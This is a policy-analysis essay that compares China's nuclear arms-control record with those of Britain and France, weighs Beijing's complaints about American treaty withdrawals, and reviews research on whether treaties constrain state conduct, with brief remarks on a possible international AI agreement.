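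The Soviet Union was also extremely secretive, yet it signed START I in 1991. By then its arsenal was as large as the American one, and the treaty gave each side the same access to the other's forces. China's secrecy is therefore a reason to expect long and difficult talks, especially if Beijing would have more to reveal than to learn, but it does not show that China would refuse inspection forever.

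This lesson applies only partly to AI. An agreement might require governments to declare large data centers. Many of these belong to companies, so the fear of a first strike would apply less directly to them than to military AI systems. China's nuclear record gives little reason to expect it to disclose its military AI systems early.

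## Britain and France as a comparison for China

The United States and Russia each have at least eight times as many warheads as China, and they spent half a century negotiating limits on each other's arsenals. Britain and France are more like China. Neither was ever party to New START or the treaties before it, and each has between 250 and 300 warheads, according to StratNews Global's *Kremlin Calls For Inclusion Of British, French Arsenals In Nuclear Disarmament Talks*. China also has hundreds of warheads and stayed outside those treaties, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes all three countries as nuclear powers. Britain and France are therefore a reasonable comparison for judging whether China's record is unusual for a country in its position.

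France describes its forces much as China does. China says it keeps its weapons at the minimum level its security requires. The French Defence Ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure updated in June 2026, says France keeps its own at the lowest level the strategic environment permits and does not try to match larger arsenals. Both governments say disarmament must not reduce any country's security, and both deny taking part in an arms race.

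France is also the closer match historically. Britain helped negotiate the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign it and went on testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Both stayed out of the NPT for more than two decades. In 1991, the two countries still had very similar records of joining nuclear treaties.

### American allies with smaller arsenals

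An obvious objection to this comparison is that Britain and France are American allies. The United States has promised to defend them, so they can accept small nuclear forces more easily than China, which regards the United States as its main adversary. China's only nuclear-armed treaty ally is North Korea, whose arsenal is far smaller than China's. Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. France builds its own weapons and takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning, but the French Defence Ministry cites NATO statements going back to 1974 that the British and French forces add to the alliance's deterrence. In July 2025, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces.

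Britain and France give up less by exercising restraint than China would by doing the same, so it would be unfair to blame Beijing for every difference. This also makes British and French conduct a weaker guide to what China will do.

By the American estimate, China's stockpile in 2020 was about the same size as Britain's and smaller than France's. China now has about 620 warheads, more than Britain and France combined, and its stockpile is still growing. The comparison therefore fits China's record up to 2020 better than its conduct since.

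Britain and France also have more experience than China with arms control in general. They accepted limits on their tanks and artillery, verified by inspection, under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, and they still allow observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. Both have joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which China, Russia and the United States have not joined. So although no treaty has capped their warheads, there is more evidence of how they behave under binding limits than there is for China.

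### The three records side by side

| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Ratified 1968 | Acceded August 1992 | Acceded March 1992 |
| Last nuclear test | November 1991 | January 1996 | July 1996 (last acknowledged) |
| Test ban treaty | Ratified 1998 | Ratified 1998 | Signed 1996, never ratified |
| Test site | None of its own; used Nevada | Dismantled | Lop Nur, still active |
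| Fissile material for weapons | Announced an end to production in 1995 | Ended production and dismantled its plants | Probably stopped around 1990, but never declared a halt |
| Published stockpile figures | A ceiling of 260; no operational figures since 2021 | "Under 300" from 2008; none since March 2026 | None |
| Direction of the arsenal | Higher ceiling since 2021 | Increase ordered in March 2026 | Roughly tripled since 2020 |

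Joining the NPT did not require France or China to give up any weapons, but it forbade them to help other countries acquire the bomb. Both had given such help before joining. France helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s, and American officials concluded in 1983 that China had assisted Pakistan's weapons program. Britain, by contrast, was one of the treaty's original depositary governments.

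France and China had similar nuclear testing records in 1995 and 1996. In May 1995 the members of the NPT agreed that the nuclear powers should exercise "utmost restraint" until a test ban took effect. China tested within days, and France ended a three-year pause that September. The two countries stopped testing about six months apart and signed the test ban treaty on the same day.

Unlike China, Britain and France ratified the test ban. They did so together in April 1998, before the US Senate had voted and without waiting for any other nuclear power. That weakens the suggestion that China could not reasonably move before Washington. But China would have given up more by ratifying. Britain had conducted 45 tests, the same number as China, though it also had access to American weapons data under a 1958 agreement. France had conducted about 210 tests and was building a simulation program to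 replace testing, with supercomputers, X-ray equipment and a giant laser that recreates some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion. China had no ally providing weapons data and had conducted far fewer tests than France.

France also dismantled its Pacific test site and would have to build or borrow another before it could test again. This makes its promise not to test more credible than a moratorium alone. Britain deserves less credit, because it had relied on the Nevada site since the 1960s and had nowhere to test once the United States stopped. China has kept Lop Nur open, but the United States and Russia have kept their sites too, so China's decision is unusual only when compared with France's.

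The difference over fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in warheads, may matter more for the future. France recycles its existing stock and supports a treaty that would ban new production for weapons. Unless it builds new plants, that stock limits how far it can enlarge its arsenal. China has not promised to stop production, and its new reactors could supply plutonium for more warheads. Britain and France stopped when they already had more than they needed, but stopping now would limit the growth of China's arsenal, which explains both Beijing's reluctance and why a Chinese halt would be valuable.

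### Britain in 2021 and France in 2026

Britain and France would have looked better in the last two rows of the table a few years ago. Britain disclosed in 2010 that it had no more than 225 warheads and planned to cut them to 180 by the mid-2020s. In its March 2021 review of defense and foreign policy, the government abandoned that plan and set a ceiling of 260, citing new technological and doctrinal threats.

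Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, described the change as a 40 percent increase, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia wants UK and France in nuclear talks the US wants China* (2021). He was comparing the new ceiling of 260 with the planned 180, which Britain had not reached. Compared with the old ceiling of 225, the increase was about 16 percent. British officials have said that 260 is a limit, not a target. It is hard to tell whether the stockpile has grown, because under the same review Britain stopped publishing figures for operational warheads and for the warheads and missiles deployed on submarines.

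The British government defended the change much as Chinese scholars defend Beijing's secrecy, by saying that uncertainty helps to deter an attack. The argument is weaker in Britain's case, because Britain always has a missile submarine hidden at sea. However, Britain still publishes a ceiling, which China has never done.

France went further on March 2, 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron announced at the Île Longue submarine base that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads (Macron, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026). It is the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). Macron gave four reasons: improving missile defenses, the rise of regional powers, the possibility of France's adversaries acting together, and the spread of nuclear weapons.

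Macron also said that France would stop giving figures for its arsenal, to cut short speculation. Secrecy seems more likely to encourage speculation than to stop it. Public Sénat's *Dissuasion nucléaire* notes that France had until then given a figure of under 300. The Defence Ministry maintains that neither decision changes France's commitment to the lowest possible level of forces or to "adequate" transparency about its doctrine and capabilities. By that reasoning, France can build more warheads, stop publishing their number and still be at its minimum. China's "minimum level" is uninformative because it is just as flexible.

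Outsiders can still work out much more about France's arsenal than about China's. The ministry's brochure gives the number of French missile submarines (four), the range of their missiles, the number of air force squadrons with a nuclear role (two) and the bases they use. France's increase also starts from a figure it had published for 18 years. France's force has less room to grow than China's, which has 320 new silos. If France doubled its arsenal, it would still have fewer warheads than China has now.

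### China's refusal and the argument from scale

China has consistently rejected American proposals for three-way talks on nuclear arms. On February 3, 2026, two days before New START expired, its foreign ministry called demands that China take part unfair and unreasonable (Zhang, 2026, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*). On the day the treaty expired, ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would not join disarmament negotiations "for the time-being" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026*). He also urged Washington to respond to Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits.

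Lin's reason was the size of China's arsenal. AFP translated him as saying that China's capabilities were on a "totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia (*China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*, carried by Prothom Alo). The ministry's English transcript uses the flatter phrase "by no means at the same level".

The difference in arsenal size does make a three-way limit hard to set. If China accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, it could more than double its stockpile and still comply. If all three countries accepted a limit near China's present level, the United States and Russia would have to eliminate most of their weapons. If each country had a different limit, China would be agreeing by treaty to permanent inferiority. In 2020 Fu Cong said that China would join talks the next day if the United States came down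 to China's level, which he knew Washington would not do.

But the difference in scale is mainly an argument against cuts. China could still discuss a freeze, exchange data or agree to notify the United States before missile launches, none of which requires arsenals of equal size. When Beijing suspended arms control consultations with Washington in July 2024, it cited American arms sales to Taiwan, not the size of the arsenals. China has never said how large its arsenal would have to be, or how small the others', before it would negotiate.

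Beijing also bases its case on its warhead count, which it will not disclose. Nobody seriously disputes that China has far fewer warheads than the United States, but the argument weakens each year as China's arsenal grows. China could show how far the argument still holds by publishing a total.

China's refusal does not by itself break the NPT. The treaty obliges all five recognized nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarmament, but the format of such talks also matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*. The association wanted Washington to seriously offer Beijing two-way talks and saw no sign that the Trump administration had taken the time to do so. China can easily defend declining one format under the treaty, but it could not easily defend declining every format for decades.

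### Whether London and Paris refuse on the same ground

Russia has asked for British and French participation much as the United States has asked for China's. In 2021, Antonov called the two countries priorities for wider talks. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September 2025 that Russia and the United States should talk first, but that negotiators would eventually have to include the British and French arsenals, StratNews Global reported. Russia's view is understandable, since British and French missiles are meant to deter Russia and would add to the American force in a war with NATO.

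France's position resembles China's. The day after New START expired, the French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) endorsed arms control between the nuclear powers "with the largest nuclear arsenals", a description that excludes France. Both countries want limits on the two largest arsenals but do not offer to limit their own. They disagree about who is responsible for the treaty's end. France blames Russia, while China directed its appeal to the United States.

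Macron was slightly more open to arms control in his March speech. He proposed that Europeans first agree on their own security interests and then negotiate with Russia, at least on conventional weapons. At the international level, he wanted to involve the United States and China, including on nuclear forces "on an equitable basis". He did not define the phrase, and it could easily mean that larger arsenals must shrink first. He also complained that China "joins nothing", which is true of agreements limiting nuclear arsenals, but France had not joined any of those either.

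Britain has taken a similar position for years. In 2007 Margaret Beckett, then foreign secretary, said that Britain would willingly put its weapons, one percent of the world's warheads, into negotiations once it was useful to include them. She accepted negotiations in principle but left the timing open, as China does.

Britain and France also argue that their arsenals are too small to include, and their figures support the argument better than China's do. Neither has faced much pressure, however, because the United States has not asked its allies to join the talks and Russia has been willing to wait. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) suggested starting with Britain and France in any attempt to widen the talks, but observed that nobody had devised incentives that would attract countries outside the US-Russian negotiations. The same problem applies to Britain, France and China, because a country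 with a few hundred warheads has little to gain from limits on its own force unless it gets something in return, such as limits on the missile defenses that could stop its missiles.

### The Shenzhen declaration

The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, met without Britain and France and issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. Three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

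Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms control talks and set no date for the dialogue, and that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. Putin acknowledged that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Xi spoke at the meeting of ultimately achieving a world without nuclear weapons, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, but the joint text does not mention disarmament.

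In January 2022, the five recognized nuclear powers had used the same sentence about nuclear war and added that they wanted to work toward a world without nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association points out. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and soon began making nuclear threats. The five have also held a dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. There is little reason yet to think a three-way dialogue would do better, although it might because it is smaller or because the leaders themselves announced it.

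The declaration is still a small change for China, which agreed to discuss nuclear risks in the three-way format it rejects for arms reductions. This is consistent with its argument from scale, since a false alarm or a misread missile launch can start a war whatever the size of the arsenals. But China can no longer cite scale as a reason to avoid all three-way talks on nuclear weapons. The first test will be whether the dialogue produces anything specific, such as an agreement to give notice of missile launches.

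### What size does not excuse

China's refusal to negotiate reductions looks fairly ordinary compared with the British and French positions. Its secrecy looks less unusual than it did before 2021, in large part because Britain and France have moved toward Chinese practice. Critics who treat the refusal or the secrecy as proof that China cannot be trusted would have to explain why they do not say the same of France.

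The differences that count against China involve steps that a small nuclear power can take alone or through a treaty open to all states. France had a record of refusal much like China's, but within a few years of changing course it ratified the test ban, dismantled its test site and closed its fissile material plants. It did not wait for the United States or Russia to cut their arsenals to its size. China could ratify the test ban, declare a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, or publish a ceiling on its stockpile without having to destroy any warheads.

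Some of these steps would be harder for China than for France, particularly while China is still building up its arsenal. That is a reason to call China's choices strategic rather than lawless, since none of them breaks a treaty. But the comparison supports Beijing only in part, because Britain and France accepted several constraints when their arsenals were shrinking or stable, while China is asking for the same patience as its own arsenal grows. The Arms Control Association proposes that all five powers freeze their nuclear forces, particularly long-range missiles and bombers. Under that freeze, China would have to stop well short of its projected 1,000 warheads, and France would have to reverse the order Macron gave in March.

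## How Beijing cites American conduct

Chinese officials usually give the size of their arsenal as the reason for staying out of nuclear negotiations, but they also complain that Washington has left treaties, sells weapons to Taiwan and blocks China from buying some technology. Some of these complaints are fair. It is less clear that they explain China's positions, several of which predate the American actions.

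### What the official texts name

In its defense white paper of July 2019, shortly before the INF Treaty ended, the Chinese government said that the United States had "adopted unilateral policies" and undermined global strategic stability. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019) found the passages on nuclear policy almost unchanged from the 2015 edition. The main difference was a darker view of other countries, including criticism of Russia's nuclear modernization. The United States had left the Iran deal a year earlier, but the government said only that the Iranian nuclear issue had taken "an unexpected turn".

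*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, is more direct about treaties but avoids naming the country it criticizes. It criticizes "a certain country" for withdrawing from the ABM and INF treaties. A footnote gives the full titles of both, which include the United States, so the country is easy to identify.

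The white paper names only two American withdrawals, from the ABM and INF treaties, far fewer than Fu Cong listed in 2020. It describes the Iran deal as an agreement China helped to conclude and does not mention that the United States left it. The focus on the ABM and INF treaties makes sense, because leaving them freed the United States to build weapons that worry China. The white paper also condemns America's planned Golden Dome missile shield and the deployment of medium-range missiles in Asia.

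The white paper leaves out Russia's 9M729 missile, so a reader would not learn that Washington had accused Moscow of breaking the INF Treaty first. It also presents China's record generously by including the test ban treaty, which China has not ratified, in its annex of treaties that China has "joined".

The Chinese government criticizes technology controls in the same paragraph as the treaty exits. It accuses "a handful of countries" of a "small yard with high fences" mentality and of holding back developing countries in the name of nonproliferation. Rust reads this as aimed at the Biden administration, which used a similar phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, including advanced AI. In the section on military AI, the Chinese government says it wants to eliminate "deliberately created sci-tech barriers".

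After New START expired, Chinese officials added it to their complaints. At a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May, the Chinese Delegation (2026) urged the "relevant country" to consider Russia's offer to keep the treaty's limits, which had ended almost three months earlier. It also asked for:

- further cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals;
- an end to missile defenses that undermine strategic stability;
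- the return of nuclear weapons deployed in other countries;
- a treaty in which the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

### Evidence that Washington is unreliable

On February 23, 2026, after the United States had repeated its charge that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that false accusations would damage American credibility and that other countries should question the "real intention" behind Washington's proposal for multilateral nuclear talks (Shen, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, 2026). Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States was harming its own reputation by "shirking arms control obligations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February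 25, 2026*, 2026).

Shen's argument depends on the testing charge being false, and outsiders cannot establish that it is. The treaty exits would have been better evidence because nobody disputes them, but he mentioned them only in a general appeal against "withdrawing from treaties and organizations".

His proposals also do little to address his complaint. He said that if Washington doubted no-first-use promises, the nuclear powers could negotiate a legally binding agreement. Nobody could verify such an agreement, and the United States could leave it as it left the ABM Treaty. If American unreliability were the main obstacle, Beijing would probably ask for longer notice periods or stricter withdrawal clauses, but these texts contain neither request. Their closest demand is that the largest nuclear powers make their cuts "irreversible", which would at least help the cuts outlast a treaty.

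### The suspension of July 2024

American and Chinese officials held consultations on arms control in Washington in November 2023. By the following summer, a senior American official was complaining that China had declined another round and had not responded substantively to American suggestions. On July 17, 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian confirmed that China was holding off on further talks and said that responsibility lay "fully" with the United States, because it kept selling arms to Taiwan. For talks to resume, he said in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), Washington would have to respect China's "core interests" and "create necessary conditions" for dialogue.

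*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan that the State Department approved between December 2023 and June 2024, worth just over $1 billion in total. They included aircraft parts, drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. In April 2024 Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

But Washington first offered Taiwan such financing, worth $80 million, in August 2023, and China still attended the consultations that November. Arms sales therefore did not make talks impossible. The much larger sum approved in April may have changed Beijing's mind, or Beijing may have been disappointed with the talks and found the sales a convenient explanation. Beijing gave that explanation publicly only after the Americans complained.

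State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported that Chinese analysts accused Washington of shifting the blame (*US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks*, 2024).

This is the clearest case of Beijing citing American conduct as its reason for refusing to talk, and the conduct was unrelated to leaving a treaty. Beijing was also bargaining, since it offered to resume talks if Washington changed its policy on Taiwan.

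Beijing has used the end of New START to deflect a question about joining arms talks, but its stated reason for staying out is still the size of its arsenal. On February 5, 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China would not join disarmament negotiations because its arsenal was so much smaller. Six days later, a reporter asked spokesperson Lin Jian about the American call for multilateral talks. Lin did not say whether China would take part. He instead called the United States "the biggest source of disruption" to the nuclear order and said it had "simply let the New START treaty expire", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 11, 2026* (2026).

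### Export controls as an arms control issue

In 2021 China took its complaint about technology controls to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, where it proposed a resolution titled "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". According to Xinhua, this was the first arms control text that China had proposed and got passed at the UN in nearly 30 years. Cuba, Russia, Syria and Pakistan were among its 26 co-sponsors. The resolution urged export control groups to be open and transparent and not to restrict developing countries. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the subject and report back.

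Before the vote, Chinese diplomat Geng Shuang said that countries had created export controls with good intentions but often abused them. The United States was among 55 countries that voted against the resolution, according to the South China Morning Post's *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful security tech transfers*. The General Assembly adopted new versions in two later sessions, and Shen announced in February 2026 that China would submit the text again.

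The resolution builds on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries that give up nuclear weapons a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful nuclear energy. It uses almost the same words but applies them to technology in general. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons also accept inspections that check whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. No comparable system exists for advanced chips, which can train a medical model or a military one, so exporters have no equivalent assurance about how buyers will use them.

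China also controls its own exports. The 2025 white paper praises an export control law and new rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that took effect in December 2024. China therefore objects to controls it considers abusive, not to export controls in general, and it has not proposed a neutral body to decide which controls are abusive.

Beijing has sought relief from export controls in security talks before. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019) cites Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz's account of the military talks of the 1990s, in which China wanted changes in American policy on Taiwan, export controls and military sales. But none of the official statements described here offers arms control talks in exchange for looser controls. When a reporter asked Lin about chip restrictions at the 2024 press conference where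 he announced the suspension, he condemned them as "malicious attempts" to suppress China's industry but did not connect them to the talks. The resolution puts export controls on the agenda, and China could later make them part of a bargain.

### Which came first

If American exits caused China's refusals, the refusals should have come after them. The table compares four Chinese positions or practices with American acts that Chinese officials have cited in related arguments. The first three starting dates come from Gallagher's history.

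| Chinese position or practice | When it began | Related American act |
|---|---|---|
| The countries with the largest arsenals must disarm first | By 1971 | Left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019; let New START expire in 2026 |
| Halting security talks in protest | By the 1990s | Arms sales to Taiwan in 2023 and 2024 |
| Raising export controls in security talks | 1990s | Broad controls on advanced chips from 2022 |
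| Rapid growth of the nuclear arsenal | Around 2020 | Left the ABM Treaty in 2002; let New START expire in 2026 |

China told the UN in 1971 that the two countries with the most nuclear weapons should lead the way in disarming. In 1982 it said that if the United States and the Soviet Union halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, China would stop too and join talks on further cuts.

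Washington and Moscow have since cut their stockpiles by far more than half, though both still improve their weapons. Beijing has meanwhile changed the size of the cuts it demands. In 2020 Fu asked the United States to reduce its arsenal to the size of China's, and the 2025 white paper calls for more "drastic and substantive" cuts and promises to join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". American treaty withdrawals cannot explain a position that China took three decades before the first of them, although they may have helped to harden it.

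China has been breaking off talks for decades. It suspended military contacts with the United States in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. The United States has done the same, including after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The growth of the arsenal fits the American explanation somewhat better. It began well after the United States left the ABM Treaty, so American missile defenses may have contributed to it, but it also began years before New START expired. *China in a World with No U.S.-Russia Treaty-Based Arms Control* (Zhao 2019) cited an estimate that without New START the United States could have at most 22 percent more strategic warheads by the late 2020s. Zhao thought such an increase would do little to weaken China's ability to retaliate, which depends more on whether American sensors can find its missiles.

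The best evidence that American conduct influences Beijing is that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, when that conduct was improving. Washington and Moscow had signed the INF Treaty and START I and promised to bring many shorter-range nuclear weapons home. Joining also offered China better access to American nuclear technology, but Gallagher argues that this alone would not have persuaded its leaders. If she is right, a series of American withdrawals from arms control agreements could plausibly make them less willing to accept new limits.

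### When an exit justifies a refusal

An American withdrawal from a treaty is evidence about American promises and does not make China's more credible, so citing it does not answer someone who doubts that China would keep an AI agreement.

Chinese officials make the same kind of argument outside arms control. In July 2024 the United States and the European Union expressed support for a 2016 ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. Lin replied that Washington "selfishly refuses to accede" to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 12, 2024*, 2024). The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, but the United States breaks no obligation by staying out of the convention, whereas China ratified it in 1996 and rejects a ruling made under it.

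American withdrawals from treaties are more relevant to whether China should accept a mutual limit. A cap on Chinese missiles would be riskier for Beijing if the United States could build as many interceptors as it liked, and no treaty has prevented that since 2002. Inspections would add another risk, because the United States could learn which Chinese silos held missiles, then withdraw on six months' notice and keep that information. An AI agreement that opened data centers to foreign inspectors would carry the same risk.

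Beijing's complaint about the INF Treaty is weaker, because China's own missiles were one of Washington's reasons for leaving. Zhao notes that limits on the other two powers benefited China's security for decades, so China has good reason to regret losing them.

China could take some steps, such as publishing a ceiling on its stockpile, without an American promise. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, a year after the United States renounced its signature, so an American refusal does not always stop Beijing from making a commitment.

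### Distrust and tactics

Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the United States and China start from different ideas of security. In Gallagher's summary of his argument, Americans look for threats and try to deter them, while Chinese officials worry about "challenges", including the danger of falling behind in a technology that others could use against them. On that view, an export control that keeps China behind is a security problem. Beijing often discusses chips and missiles together, which may therefore reflect a sincere belief as well as a negotiating tactic.

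Gallagher similarly argues that Chinese leaders care more about whether Washington regards China as an adversary than about exact numbers of weapons, which would explain why they want a no-first-use agreement that Americans consider worthless. Rust adds that Beijing prioritizes preventing crises over managing them. A government that thinks this way may see little point in discussing nuclear risks while the United States is arming Taiwan. American officials conclude instead that such talks matter most when relations are bad.

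Other specialists think the complaints are mainly tactical. Liang writes that Beijing has long used the "special and primary" responsibility of the largest nuclear powers to justify avoiding serious arms control. Weitz, whom Gallagher quotes and disagrees with, called China's policy "free-riding at the world's expense". Zhao takes Chinese fears of an American first strike seriously but also describes motives that have little to do with them. Some Chinese commentators believe that a bigger arsenal would win their country more respect, and the armed services can now afford weapons they previously could not.

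Gallagher suggests judging official explanations by how consistent a government's words and actions are over time. China has declared the same no-first-use policy since 1964, which supports reading that policy as sincere. But China was also demanding that others disarm first long before the United States withdrew from arms control treaties, which counts against the claim that American withdrawals keep China out of nuclear talks. Beijing may sincerely distrust Washington and also find that distrust useful. It attended arms control consultations in November 2023 even though the United States had already left both the ABM and INF treaties.

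## Whether exits and breaches predict later conduct

Chinese officials cite American treaty exits, and American officials cite Russian cheating, because both assume that a government's past conduct shows how it will treat its next agreement. But the United States has mostly left treaties openly, while the worst Russian cases and the most serious charge against China involve secret violations. How the three records compare therefore depends partly on whether a lawful exit is much less serious than a secret breach.

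### The case for the open exit

When a country gives six months' notice before leaving a treaty that limits a weapon, the other party has time to change its budget, restart its own program or offer better terms. If the country instead stays in the treaty and builds the weapon secretly, the other party keeps restraining itself without getting the same restraint in return. The Soviet germ weapons program put other countries in that position for 17 years.

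Exits and breaches affect trust in later promises differently. If a government has always announced its withdrawals and kept its obligations until they ended, its partners have some reason to think it is complying whenever it has not given notice. But they have to discount any promise they cannot check if it has cheated in secret.

*Exiting Treaties* (2005), by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, is one of the main studies of the subject. According to Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, Helfer argues that a state that leaves a treaty instead of cheating may be showing that it intends to follow the rules. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) agreed with him that exits sometimes help the treaty system work, partly because governments accept limits more readily when they can leave if circumstances change.

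*Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) adds that a withdrawing state must act in good faith and remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

A state that leaves many treaties is not necessarily hostile to cooperation. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington dissertation, identifies more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The countries with the most withdrawals, even as a share of the treaties they belonged to, were often among those most invested in cooperation, such as Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands. States left economic, labor and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. A simple count of exits would give Sweden's withdrawal from an old labor convention the same weight as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

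### When an exit does more damage

A country that needs an arms limit to last loses it whether the other side withdraws or violates it, but a violation can sometimes be reversed. The ABM Treaty is the best example. The United States discovered the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, pressed Moscow for six years and got it dismantled. The treaty survived that violation by more than a decade and ended when the United States lawfully withdrew.

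This argument depends on breaches being detected and the violator backing down. Moscow visibly corrected only one of its four main hidden breaches, the radar.

Exits also damage some agreements more than others. Von Borzyskowski examined withdrawals from 532 international organizations since 1909 and found that the organizations generally survive, although the departure of a founding member can hasten their end. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, still operates without the United States and Russia. But an agreement between two countries cannot continue after one leaves, and the INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew.

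Notice of withdrawal also gives a country less protection if it has made concessions it cannot quickly reverse. A government that has destroyed hundreds of missiles cannot replace them in six months. Its partner could wait until the missiles were gone and then legally withdraw.

An exit mainly shows how long a government will tolerate a limit, while a secret breach shows whether it is keeping one now. A negotiator would guard against exits with a longer notice period and against secret breaches with inspections. Secret breaches seem more dangerous for AI, because a government caught secretly training a prohibited model could keep a copy, whereas dismantling a radar removes the advantage it gave.

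### Whether treaties change conduct

Past compliance is hard to interpret because governments mostly join treaties they already expect to keep. Political scientists call this a selection problem, and *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) compares it to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high rates of compliance might show only that treaties require little.

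She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a country agrees not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26 percent of observations, compared with 76 percent for the others.

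Beth Simmons had used the same data in 2000 and estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. But the share of countries with restrictions had already fallen from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before acceptance. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions.

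In von Stein's model, a country accepts the article when *wγ* + *μ* > 0 and restricts payments when *xβ* + *ε* > 0. Here *w* and *x* are measurable conditions, such as economic growth, and *γ* and *β* are their weights. The terms *μ* and *ε* stand for everything unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. If that commitment makes a country both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, *μ* and *ε* will be negatively correlated. In a simple comparison, the effect of the commitment would then look like an effect of the treaty.

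She found such a correlation, of about −0.53, among the signatories. After she allowed for it, the treaty made countries 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after they had lifted restrictions, and had almost no effect from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screened out countries that were unlikely to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already plan to comply and constrain them after they join. A government may sign intending to comply and later face a temptation it did not foresee. It then has more to lose by giving in because it has made a promise. They also argued that compliance before joining may be an effect of the treaty, if governments are preparing to join.

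They objected on technical grounds that one of von Stein's variables identified signatories perfectly in the years after signing, which makes the estimates unreliable. They then ran her model with and without its correction for unmeasured selection to see how much the correction alone changed the estimates. The table gives the estimated percentage-point reduction in the chance that a country restricts payments.

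| Years since the last restriction | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The correction accounts for only about four points in each of the first two rows. Much of the remaining gap between Simmons's original estimate and von Stein's came from how each model handled time. When Simmons and Hopkins compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they found an effect close to Simmons's original one.

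The reply weakens von Stein's claim that the treaty hardly constrained anyone, but it does not remove the selection problem. In both columns the effect nearly disappears by the third row, and the corrected estimate of 12.9 points is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Treaties probably do influence conduct somewhat, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of statistical model.

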